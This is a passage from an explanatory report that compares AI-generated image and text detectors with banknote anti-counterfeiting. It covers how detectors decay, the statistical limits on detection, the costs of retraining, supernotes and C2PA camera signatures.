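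Guessing would give 50 per cent and reversing every verdict would have given 58.8 per cent, so the newer fakes still differed measurably from genuine pictures. The artefacts had changed, and training on newer images can correct that kind of error. Nakajima and Mizuno's text detectors likewise caught almost all the text from a new language model once trained on its output.

A detector can appear to decay when only the subject matter has changed. SAFE, another detector in the review, was 88.4 per cent accurate on unfamiliar generators but only 58.6 per cent on unfamiliar subject matter. More varied training data is the remedy here too.

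If a generator leaves fewer artefacts, a detector has fewer differences to learn from. Retraining may help it pick up weak differences that it previously ignored, though it will probably need more examples to learn them. Once no difference remains between generated and human-made content, more examples will not improve its accuracy.

Sharing damages artefacts because JPEG compression discards fine detail, where many of them lie. Re-digitising a picture, for instance by photographing it on a screen, can do more damage. DIRE, the detector that relies on reconstruction error, had an overall accuracy of 79.4 per cent in one test but scored 1.4 per cent on re-digitised pictures. The second figure is so far below chance that it probably covers only fakes, with DIRE passing nearly all of them as genuine. The accuracy of DRCT, which also uses reconstruction, fell less, from 89.6 to 64.3 per cent.

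These losses build up as a picture spreads. If an artefact independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each repost, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. Developers can train a detector on compressed and re-photographed copies so that it relies on the artefacts most likely to survive, but they cannot restore detail that compression has discarded. The loss is permanent for that copy, though anyone who finds the original file can still test it.

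Wear can have the opposite effect on banknotes. Bad, uneven wear often reveals a counterfeit, according to the National Academies' *Background and Motivation for the Study*.

Deliberate alteration is harder to counter, because people can adapt to each new detector. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that automatic rewording lowered one text detector's performance by about 15 per cent. Retraining on reworded examples can recover some of the loss, but only until people switch to another kind of alteration. Some alterations also remove part of the difference between AI and human content, and retraining cannot recover the accuracy lost that way.

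### How much difference is left

Statisticians measure the difference between two sources with the *total variation distance*, or TV. Take any yes-or-no test, such as whether a picture contains a certain faint grid. Compare the share of fakes that pass the test with the share of genuine items that pass it. TV is the largest gap that any possible test could produce, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it. An equivalent formula adds up the differences in probability over every possible item *x*:

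$$\text{TV} = \max_E \left|P_{\text{AI}}(E) - P_{\text{natural}}(E)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_{\text{AI}}(x) - P_{\text{natural}}(x)\right|$$

Here *E* is the set of items that pass the test. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every item with the same probability, and 1 if they have no items in common. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means that no person could ever write a text that an AI might write. Both can write "Happy birthday!", so TV is below 1.

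A detector with a fixed threshold is itself a yes-or-no test. Its true positive rate (TPR) therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by more than TV. With equal numbers of fakes and genuine items, this limits its accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

Suppose the grid appears in 60 per cent of fakes and 40 per cent of genuine pictures, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is 60 per cent. A detector can reach that accuracy by flagging every picture with the grid, and retraining will not improve on it.

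Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for the AUC. The AUC equals the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, drawn for all thresholds. Both rates run from 0 to 1, so the graph fits in a square with an area of 1. Because the true positive rate can be at most the false positive rate plus TV, the curve can never enter a triangle in the top left corner, whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle gives

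$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector can reach this maximum for only some pairs of sources. In the grid example, the best AUC is 0.60, because a fake and a genuine picture often get the same score.

| TV | Best accuracy with equal numbers | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
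|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

The last column matters most to anyone who might accuse a student of cheating. To catch 90 per cent of AI-written essays while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human-written ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. Detection can therefore become useless for some purposes even when AI writing is still quite different from human writing.

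### Are generators approaching the limit?

Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real essays or photographs, because there are too many possible ones, but a detector's results set a minimum for it. In the study by Desai and colleagues, two detectors each caught 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts with almost no false alarms, so TV for that collection must have been about 0.97 or higher, apart from sampling error.

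One detector's poor result doesn't set an upper limit on how well images can be detected, because a better detector may exist. FOX did barely better than guessing on images from FLUX.2 Klein, but DeFake's AUC of 0.865 on the same images implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.48.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder because more advanced language models would produce text with a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. In the first of two tests, they invented an artificial language with three-word texts, so that they could calculate TV exactly, and trained networks of different sizes to imitate it. Larger networks came closer to the invented language.

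The second test compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web pages OpenAI had trained it on. The researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word, or piece of a word, with its group, which left few enough combinations to count. The estimated total variation (TV) between the GPT-2 text and the web pages fell as the models got larger.

This is limited evidence about current models. Replacing words with groups discards most of the information in a text, so the estimates are lower bounds on the true TV, and a lower bound can fall while the true value stays the same. Also, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict human text, while companies now also train chatbots to produce answers that users like, which can give the chatbots a style of their own. A more capable model may therefore be no closer to human writing, as Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest.

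### What 200 samples can do

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to one sample at a time. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can examine hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, even a small difference between human and AI posts becomes easy to detect.

Suppose an account has 200 posts, and a certain turn of phrase appears in 60 per cent of AI posts and 40 per cent of human ones. TV for a single post is again 0.2. The phrase will appear in about 120 of a bot's posts and about 80 of a person's, so a detector can flag any account where it appears in more than 100. The standard deviation is about 7 posts, which puts the threshold nearly three standard deviations from both averages.

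| Independent posts from one source | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

The example is not an unusually easy one. For any two sources with a TV of 0.2, the best detector will be wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of accounts with 200 independent posts. The number of samples needed does rise quickly as the sources converge. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number *n* required for a given AUC grows in line with

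$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\text{AUC}}\right)$$

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples. If TV is exactly 0, no number is enough.

The experiments support the general idea better than the exact size of the gain. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.73 when it judged one text at a time and 0.97 when it judged two from the same source. If the scores had followed bell curves, a second independent text would have raised the AUC only to about 0.81, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably contributed.

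A single photograph counts as one sample, even though it has millions of pixels. If TV is 0.2 for whole pictures, that figure already includes all the evidence in the pixels combined, so cutting a picture into 200 pieces adds nothing. A longer text can provide more evidence than a short one, but its sentences share a subject and a style, so they are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their formula to dependent samples and found that stronger dependence raises the number of samples needed.

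Schnell makes the same point by comparing detection with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen respondent to work out whether it is a machine. Unlike the interrogator, who can always ask another question, a detector has only the finished text.

Combining samples also fails if they come from different sources. If someone writes half of an account's 200 posts and generates the rest, the telltale phrase will appear in about 100 of the 200, but that count doesn't help judge any particular post.

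Counterfeit investigators often have many samples from one source. According to the National Research Council, the Secret Service classifies the fakes it receives by characteristics that reveal their source and records them in a database. A shopkeeper with one suspicious note or a newspaper editor with one suspicious photograph has to decide on much less evidence.

### Is image detection "unwinnable"?

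*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proved that detection fails if a generator produces every picture with exactly the same probability as the genuine source, which makes the total variation distance (TV) between them 0. The proof also covers unequal numbers of real and fake pictures. If 70 per cent of pictures are genuine, a detector can then be at most 70 per cent accurate, which it can achieve by calling every picture genuine.

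They also tested which kinds of pictures are hardest to judge. They took 19 collections of images, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, and reduced or padded every image to 32 by 32 pixels. For each collection, they trained a diffusion model to produce imitations, then trained six detectors to tell the imitations from the originals.

Four of the detectors were small networks of two sizes that received either the pixels or their Fourier transform. The other two used ResNet-18, a larger pretrained network. The researchers trained only the final layer of one and fine-tuned all of the other.

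Complexity here is a collection's compressed size divided by its original size. Handwritten digits compress well because they look much alike, while food photographs vary more and compress poorly. The table shows six of the 19 collections.

| Collection | Complexity | Average accuracy of six detectors | Accuracy of fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.163 | 81.7% | 96.0% |
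| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.395 | 76.3% | 94.8% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 0.538 | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.701 | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| Abdominal scans (OrganAMNIST) | 0.719 | 80.4% | 96.8% |
| Food (Food101) | 0.747 | 84.8% | 99.9% |

On average, the detectors did best at medium complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator can learn simple pictures almost perfectly, while its mistakes are hard to detect when pictures are very varied. At medium complexity, the generator makes mistakes and the genuine pictures are regular enough for those mistakes to be noticeable.

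Accuracy falls at high complexity mostly because the smaller detectors are weak. The smallest network working from pixels was only 57.7 per cent accurate on food photographs, but the fine-tuned network was 99.9 per cent accurate on the same pictures, so the real and fake ones still differed in ways the small network could not detect. Even the fine-tuned network did slightly worse on the simplest collections, which supports the other half of the explanation.

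A further test used the abdominal scans at 32, 64 and 128 pixels across. Accuracy improved with resolution, and all the detectors were very accurate at 128 pixels. Larger pictures contain more detail to examine, but the diffusion model also imitated them less faithfully. Fakes from a generator better suited to large pictures might have been harder to detect.

These results do not show that detection is bound to fail. The fine-tuned network was at least 99 per cent accurate on 14 of the 19 collections and never fell below 93.8 per cent, which implies a TV of at least 0.88 in every collection. The proof applies only when the two sources are identical, and none of the generators came close to matching its source. Aczel and colleagues' prediction that the battle will "eventually be lost" assumes that future generators will approach perfect imitation.

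The experiment is weak evidence for or against that future. The researchers trained every detector on images from the generator it had to catch, so the high scores don't measure how well detectors handle generators they weren't trained on. They used one type of generator and tiny images, and did not compare successive generations of models. A study that followed the best available detectors across many years of generators would be a better test.

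Still, the proof does rule out a permanent advantage for detectors. A generator has a fixed target in principle, and the mathematics allows it to get arbitrarily close. It can usually evade detection without reaching that target. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that allows one false alarm per hundred genuine pictures will miss at least 79 per cent of fakes.

### Supernotes and the issuer's advantage

A few counterfeit banknotes have come close to this limit, at least for people who check by sight and touch. *Supernotes* are a family of fake $50 and $100 notes first detected in 1989. According to the *Statement of Michael Merritt* (2006), a Secret Service official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the counterfeiters used the same printing methods as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, on paper of similar composition with coloured fibres, a security thread and a watermark. The notes often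 went undetected until they reached the Federal Reserve.

The makers of the supernotes also kept improving them. New versions corrected the flaws that banks and police had used to recognise earlier ones, and some copied the redesigned genuine notes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency*, the Secret Service traced supernotes to North Korea, although some observers and other governments doubted that the country could produce such good counterfeits.

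The National Research Council wrote in 2006 that supernotes duplicated nearly all the security features of the $50 and $100. They would fool most people who handle cash and even some machines, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service could still identify them. Merritt added that people could learn to recognise them with minimal training. So a nearly perfect copy can still be detectable to someone who knows what to check.

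TV helps explain this because its value depends on what the observer measures. It may be close to 0 for a hurried cashier's glance at a supernote and close to 1 for readings from a good machine. The National Academies describe machines that check magnetic ink, patterns visible in infrared light and the paper's glow under ultraviolet light. The simplest machines use one feature, while the most advanced use ten or more measurements. The Federal Reserve, which has 28 cash-processing facilities (Atlanta Fed, 2025), can check returned notes there by machine.

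If a digital picture has no provenance record, a detector can measure only its pixels. A better detector can analyse them more thoroughly, but a generator can in principle produce any arrangement of pixels that a camera can.

The need to print supernotes physically also limited the damage they could do. The Secret Service seized about $50 million of them in just over 16 years, compared with more than $380 million in fakes from Colombia. In 2005 Interpol asked the printing industry not to sell sensitive equipment and supplies to North Korea. If someone released an image generator whose pictures matched genuine photographs, anyone with a copy could make unlimited pictures without special paper or a press.

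Supernotes did harm even in small numbers. In Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, many banks and shops refused all $100 notes after a few small batches turned up.

The issuer's greatest advantage is control over genuine notes. The Bureau makes every note to a specification, so it knows exactly what a real one should be like. Human writing has no specification and varies with the writer's age, education, profession and native language. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. The figure fell to 11.6 per cent after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary.

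Liang and colleagues linked the false alarms to the essays' low perplexity. Detectors built for a narrower purpose can avoid this problem. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors for graduate admissions test essays were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But those detectors had to recognise only one kind of human writing, and human writing changes as people adopt AI tools.

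When counterfeits look too much like real banknotes, the issuer can add a new feature to every note it prints. Existing fakes lack the feature, so fakes immediately become easier to tell from new notes, at least until forgers copy it. The maker of a classifier cannot change the photographs people take or the essays they write. If generators come to match those photographs and essays, the classifier's maker can restore the difference only with help from whoever makes the cameras or the generators.

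## Can a classifier be renewed as a banknote is, and how often?

A developer can retrain a classifier in about a day, while a new banknote takes more than a decade. But the developer usually has to wait for a new generator to appear, whereas the Treasury can start work on a new security feature before copiers can reproduce the old ones.

### The work behind each renewal

The Bureau of Engraving and Printing allows more than a decade for research on new security features, followed by years of testing them in trial notes. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Bureau of Engraving and Printing's Implementation of Security Features* (2020) gives 6 to 10 years for a single feature. That time includes buying equipment to test and then produce the feature, which may still fail. Designers cannot finish a note until its features work, because moving one feature can change the whole layout.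 In early 2020, the Bureau had still not settled the security features of the new $10 note, due in 2026.

Print trials follow in stages, and the Bureau uses the results of each to adjust the design, materials and presses. Problems at this stage can set a note back by years. An early schedule called for the current $100 note to be in circulation by March 2008, but trouble with its complexity, a security feature and the printing delayed it until October 2013.

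The Bureau also has to prepare the more than 10 million machines that handle dollars around the world to accept the new notes, so it gives samples to the manufacturers and to the Federal Reserve's technology office. The public sees the design only six to eight months before issue, because an earlier unveiling would help counterfeiters.

| Stage | New banknote | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Find a signal | Research a feature that copiers cannot reproduce | Collect samples from the new generator |
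| Define what is genuine | Write a specification | Collect and label genuine items |
| Build | Buy equipment and materials, make plates | Retrain |
| Test | Run successive print trials | Try items left out of training, set a new threshold |
| Distribute | Prepare machines, inform the public, issue the notes | Replace the model on a server, or get users to install it |
| Time | More than a decade | About a day of training, plus collection and testing |

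Labelling is easy when developers generate the fakes themselves. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled images from 26 recent generators. They ran 15 of the generators on their own machines, used six through online services, and reused existing images from the other five to save money. Fakes collected from social networks take more work to label, because someone has to establish where each one came from.

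### Who can act first

In 1993 the National Research Council foresaw 1,200 dpi printers and could recommend features that higher resolution would not defeat. Classifier developers have no such forecast, because nobody knows which artefacts a future generator will leave. Users are therefore exposed from the day a generator appears until they get an updated classifier. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 27 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites, and faster training would not have helped until someone had collected text from GPT-5.

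Issuers do not always use their head start. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, counterfeiting of the $50 began to rise steadily in 2015. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing started developing a replacement in August 2017, and in 2018 the Treasury Secretary approved moving it ahead of the $5. The planned issue date is 2028, thirteen years after the rise began. A classifier updated a few weeks after each new generator's release would leave its users exposed for much less time.

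### What retraining recovers

A classifier can sometimes detect a new generator's images before training on them, if the generator resembles older ones. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. They added the generators in order of release and tested the detector on all 14 after each addition. Once the detector had trained on a generator, it separated that generator's images from real ones with an AUC of 1 and caught at least 96 per cent of the generated images.

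The detector also improved on generators it had not yet been trained on. After the fifth addition to its training data, its AUC was at least 0.98 on most of the later generators. Training on Latent Diffusion improved its results on Stable Diffusion, which was developed from Latent Diffusion. Its accuracy on Adobe's Firefly, however, was still fairly low after training on the other 13 generators. Before training on OpenAI's GLIDE, the detector caught only 15 per cent of GLIDE's images, but its AUC on them was 1, so it needed only a new threshold.

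Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, turned this procedure into a standard test with 36 generators released between March 2017 and August 2024. They sorted the generators by date into nine groups of four. In each round, a detector trains on every group so far and is then tested on the next one. The test images are compressed, blurred and resized to imitate online sharing. On a workstation with one graphics card, all nine rounds took between 5 and 26 hours, depending on the detector.

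Performance dropped most when detectors trained on generators up to mid-2022 were tested on a group made up of DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. It dropped less on the diffusion models of late 2021. As with text, the worst losses coincided with particular releases.

In November 2025 the same laboratory used the test to compare training methods. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) reports the following AUCs, averaged over the rounds, for detectors built on four pretrained networks.

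| Pretrained network | AUC on the next four generators | AUC on generators already in training |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| CLIP (large) | 0.921 | 0.982 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.888 | 0.954 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.851 | 0.920 |

The difference between the columns is a rough measure of what retraining recovers. It is only rough because the two columns cover different generators.

Better training improved the DINOv2 detector without any samples from the future generators. The researchers trained it for longer and on images that had been JPEG-compressed up to three times. Its average AUC on the next four generators rose to 0.974, which closed more than half of the gap to 0.993.

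A detector's verdicts would be less accurate than these figures suggest. In the original AI-GenBench tests, a DINOv2 detector with an average AUC of 0.942 on the next generators was only 84 per cent accurate. The collection also includes no generator newer than August 2024.

### Retraining for the generators of 2025 and 2026

Ding and colleagues, who cover the later period, tested 15 detectors as released by their developers. On equal numbers of genuine and generated images, none was more than 55.4 per cent accurate. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images, half of them genuine and half generated, with an average of about 240 fakes per generator. The table shows five of the detectors, with all figures in per cent.

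| Detector | Fakes caught, before → after | Genuine images wrongly flagged, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1 → 88.2 | 0.7 → 13.9 | 49.7 → 87.1 |
| LTD | 3.7 → 97.8 | 3.7 → 23.6 | 50.0 → 87.1 |
| CNND | 9.4 → 86.6 | 3.8 → 16.9 | 52.8 → 84.8 |
| SAFE | 0.2 → 56.2 | 0.2 → 40.5 | 50.0 → 57.9 |
| BSF | 0.1 → 75.8 | 0.1 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 56.1 |

CNND dates from 2020, so a six-year-old design can still work on current images if given current examples. A new threshold alone could not have produced these gains, because AIDE's average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, rose from 51.0 to 94.5 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this collection.

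However, every detector in the table wrongly flagged far more genuine images after retraining. AIDE's error rate on these images rose from fewer than one in a hundred to about one in seven. A redesigned banknote can cause a similar problem, since a cash machine without an update may reject a genuine new note. The Bureau prevents this by preparing the machines before the notes are issued.

The retrained detectors did much worse on images from other collections. On one, DailyBench, AIDE caught 84 per cent of the fakes but also flagged 79 per cent of the genuine images as fake, and LTD flagged 90 per cent of the genuine images. All the genuine images in the training data came from one set of web pictures selected for their looks, and the detectors had probably learned what was typical of that set. Developers therefore need fresh and varied genuine items as well as new fakes.

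Some detectors can be updated with very few new fakes. *Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that processes images through separate channels, some of which respond mainly to genuine pictures and others to fakes. When a new generator appears, the update steers its images away from the channels for genuine pictures and changes little else in the detector. Updating with ten images from the commercial generator Doubao Seedream 4.0 raised performance on its output from 20.4 to 73.1 per cent. Anyone with access to a public generator can make ten images in minutes, so this method could shorten the period of exposure, though many fakes would still go undetected.

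### Old designs and old generators stay in circulation

The Treasury does not recall old notes, so a redesign protects the public only gradually. In 2002, six years after the redesign, more than a quarter of the fake $100 notes that the Federal Reserve found still copied the old design.

Old generators remain available too, and their images keep circulating. An updated classifier has to recognise both old and new fakes, and careless retraining can make it worse at recognising the old ones. When Pellegrini and colleagues updated their detectors using only the latest four generators, the average AUC on all generators so far fell from 0.993 to 0.962 for DINOv2 and from 0.920 to 0.821 for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Both also did worse on the next four generators, so the old examples also helped with detecting future fakes.

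Retraining takes less computation if the detector keeps only some of the old images and uses fewer of them over time. In the best version, it trains on all the images from the newest generators and on a shrinking share of the older ones. With DINOv2, this gave an AUC of 0.987 on generators already in training and 0.934 on the next four, close to the results of full retraining. It took 43 per cent as much computation as full retraining on average, and the researchers project this to fall to about 12 per cent after 20 years of updates.

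A banknote eventually runs out of room for old security features. Epstein and colleagues found no such limit when they trained a detector on 14 generators, since it remained almost perfect on the early ones after learning the later ones.

A company that runs a detector on its own servers can retire a version in a day, as Pangram did in September 2026, but old copies that users have downloaded can remain in use for years, as old banknotes do.

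### Modelling genuine images instead of fakes

Developers would need to retrain less often if a detector learned what genuine photographs have in common. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artifacts*, argue that this should be a steadier target than artefacts. Physics and camera hardware constrain photographs, whereas artefacts change with every generator. Their method, REM, works in three steps:

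1. **Make near-copies.** One network compresses a genuine photograph into a list of numbers. The researchers change some of the numbers slightly at random, and another network rebuilds the picture from them.
2. **Learn the boundary.** The detector learns to separate photographs from their near-copies, which forces it to draw a tight boundary around the genuine ones.
3. **Allow for sharing.** Training also includes compressed and altered versions, so that the boundary stays in the same place after a picture has spread online.

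REM did 7.5 per cent better on average than the best earlier methods across eight tests. The gain was 18.4 per cent on a collection that included images from recent generators. The researchers had shared many of these images through apps, cropped them or captured them as screenshots.

These results support the method but not yet the claim that it will need less renewal, because the researchers did not test one fixed detector against successive years of generators. Genuine photographs may also vary more than the argument assumes, since the retrained detectors in AIGI-26 failed mainly on genuine images from unfamiliar collections. REM's near-copies all come from a network that rebuilds pictures from compressed numbers, and many image generators use a similar network as their last stage. REM may partly be detecting traces of that stage, in which case a generator without it would be a harder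 test.

A bank's sorting machine works from an exact specification, but REM has to estimate its boundary from examples. A generator whose pictures fell inside that boundary would defeat it.

### Combining several detectors

The 1987 committee advised protecting banknotes with several different technologies, and *EvoGuard* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies that advice to classifiers. A small model that handles images and text takes a picture and short descriptions of each available detector's strengths, then selects which detectors to run. If their results conflict, it can run another before giving a verdict.

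The researchers started with three detectors and later added a fourth, MIRROR, which compares a picture with a learned model of genuine images. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on genuine items, across three collections.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the three original detectors | 75.8% |
| EvoGuard with those three | 80.7% |
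| MIRROR alone | 92.0% |
| Weighted vote of all four | 91.1% |
| EvoGuard with all four | 92.7% |

Combining three mediocre detectors worked clearly better than using any one of them. When a new detector, MIRROR, was added, it accounted for most of the improvement. The other three and the coordinating model added only 0.7 percentage points to what MIRROR achieved alone, and a simple vote did slightly worse than MIRROR alone.

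EvoGuard's main practical advantage is that an operator can add a detector without retraining the coordinating model, though someone still has to build the new detector. When Zhu and colleagues made a detector available only after training and gave the model a brief description of it, accuracy came close to that of a version trained with all four detectors.

Combining detectors also helps less when they fail together. If three detectors each missed half of all fakes independently, all three would miss the same fake only one time in eight. In AIGI-26 the failures were far from independent. Twelve of the 15 released detectors caught fewer than 12 per cent of the fakes, including two that EvoGuard uses, Effort (9.3 per cent) and AIDE (0.1 per cent). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinating model may be misled if all the detectors are wrong.

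### How fast does an unchanged detector decay?

The images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X allow a rough estimate. With equal numbers of fakes and genuine images, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a detector's advantage over guessing is

$$a = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

This is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. It also equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the advantage falls from $a_0$ to $a_1$ over *t* years, and loses the same proportion each year, its half-life is

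$$h = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(a_0/a_1)}$$

About two and a half years separate the first half of 2023 from the second half of 2025.

| Detector | Accuracy, early 2023 → late 2025 | Advantage | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.16% → 54.04% | 0.483 → 0.081 | about 1 year |
| Gemma 3 | 75.44% → 65.38% | 0.509 → 0.308 | about 3.4 years |

RINE, a specialised image detector, and Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, started almost level, but RINE lost half its advantage in less than a third of the time Gemma 3 took. One example of each type is too few to attribute the difference to specialisation.

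Two endpoints cannot show that decay is exponential, because a straight line fits them equally well. On the exponential curve, RINE would keep an advantage of about 0.04 in late 2026, while on the straight line it would reach zero around the middle of that year. The decline could also have come in steps, as it did with text detectors. If RINE's final accuracy were one percentage point higher or lower, the estimated half-life would range from about 10 to 13 months. Because the kinds of fakes people posted may also have changed, these half-lives describe performance on X, not the effect of new generators alone.

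### What decay does to a verdict

Most streams of images contain far more genuine images than fakes. RINE's true positive rate fell from 74.7 to 39.3 per cent, and its accuracy figures imply that its false positive rate rose from 26.4 to 31.3 per cent. If 100 images in every 1,000 were fake, RINE would have caught about 75 fakes and wrongly flagged about 238 genuine images at the start, compared with about 39 and 282 at the end.

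| Per 1,000 images, 100 of them fake | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 75 | 39 |
| Genuine images flagged | 237 | 281 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 12% |
| Share of unflagged images that are fake | 4% | 9% |

By the end, a flag raised the probability that an image was fake only from 10 to 12 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowered it only to 9 per cent. Even in early 2023, three out of four flags would have been wrong.

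The total number of flags rose just slightly, from 312 to 320, so an operator who watched only that number would not have noticed the detector losing most of its value.

### When to test a detector and when to replace it

An average over many generators can hide a detector's decay on the newest ones, so those need a separate score. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained two detectors, B-Free and DINO-MAC, on the same images. Their AUCs were nearly equal over all 33 test generators, at 0.916 for B-Free and 0.915 for DINO-MAC, but on the 14 newest B-Free scored 0.888 and DINO-MAC 0.856. A buyer who wants a detector for next year's images should therefore prefer B-Free.

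The test should use the detector's current threshold and genuine items from the setting where it will be used. A few hundred images from a new generator are enough to reveal a large drop in detection. With 200 fakes and a true positive rate of 81 per cent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Measuring a low false positive rate takes more data. At a rate of 1 per cent, 3,000 genuine items would produce about 30 false alarms, give or take 5 or 6.

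The point at which to retire a detector depends on how reliable its flags have to be. If a share π of the items is fake and users need at least a share *q* of flags to be right, then

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that 10 per cent of items are fake and 90 per cent of flags must be right. The true positive rate then has to be at least 81 times the false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent should go once it catches fewer than 81 per cent of fakes. RINE's ratio was 2.8 in early 2023 and 1.3 in late 2025, so by this standard it was never good enough to use alone.

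A half-life turns that limit into a timetable. Suppose the detector starts with a true positive rate of 91 per cent, an advantage of 0.90. It reaches the limit when its advantage falls to 0.80, which takes

$$t = h \times \log_2\frac{0.90}{0.80} \approx 0.17\,h$$

This period is about two months with RINE's half-life and about seven with Gemma 3's. An operator can use these periods to schedule routine tests, but the detector could still fail suddenly between them, so the operator should also test it whenever a major generator appears.

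If a detector fails a test but its AUC on the new images is still high, as it was for GLIDE, resetting the threshold may be enough. If the AUC has fallen, the detector needs retraining and then another test on both old and new generators. If it still misses the limit, the operator should replace it or stop acting on its flags.

### Why the two records cannot share a graph

The Federal Reserve's counterfeit rate and a classifier's true positive rate have both fallen, but they measure different things, and a fall is an improvement only for the currency. The Federal Reserve counts fakes per million notes, so its figure depends on how many fakes forgers make, how many shops and banks catch first, and how many genuine notes are in circulation. A true positive rate is the share of fakes that the classifier catches, so it does not depend on how many there are.

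Suppose forgers offer 100 fakes for every million notes and shops catch 80 per cent of them, so that 20 get through. If forgers halve their output, 10 get through. If forgers still offer 100 but shops catch 90 per cent, 10 also get through. The Federal Reserve's figure would be the same in both cases, although shops got better at recognising fakes only in the second.

Restating the classifier's figure as the share of fakes it misses would not solve this, because it would still be a share of fakes and not of all items. A like-for-like comparison would need either the share of offered counterfeits that people refuse, or the number of AI-generated images that pass a classifier per million images. The Secret Service cannot measure the former, because it never hears about a fake that a cashier hands back.

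Data from X show how much the two measures can differ. Chrysidis and colleagues found 1,524 images labelled as AI-generated for 2023 and 5,520 for 2025. If RINE had checked them all, at its early 2023 rate for the first year and its late 2025 rate for the last, it would have missed about 390 images from 2023 and 3,350 from 2025, nearly nine times as many. The larger number of labelled images accounts for a factor of 3.6 and the detector's decay for a factor of 2.4. Part of the growth in numbers may reflect better reporting, since X introduced notes on images during 2023.

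## Can genuine recordings carry marks, as genuine notes do?

Camera makers can add a digital signature to genuine photographs as a detection signal, much as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing puts a thread in genuine notes. The signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. As with the thread, the maker chooses the signal, so detection does not depend on forgers' mistakes.

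Most signing cameras follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit is the *manifest*, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

### How a camera signs a photograph

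1. **Compute a hash.** The camera runs the picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a design for signing cameras, uses SHA-256, whose output has 256 binary digits.
2. **Sign it.** The camera combines the hash and its statements about the picture with a private key, and attaches the resulting signature to the file. It also attaches a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
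3. **Check it.** The viewer's software computes the hash again, uses the public key to test whether the signature fits, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

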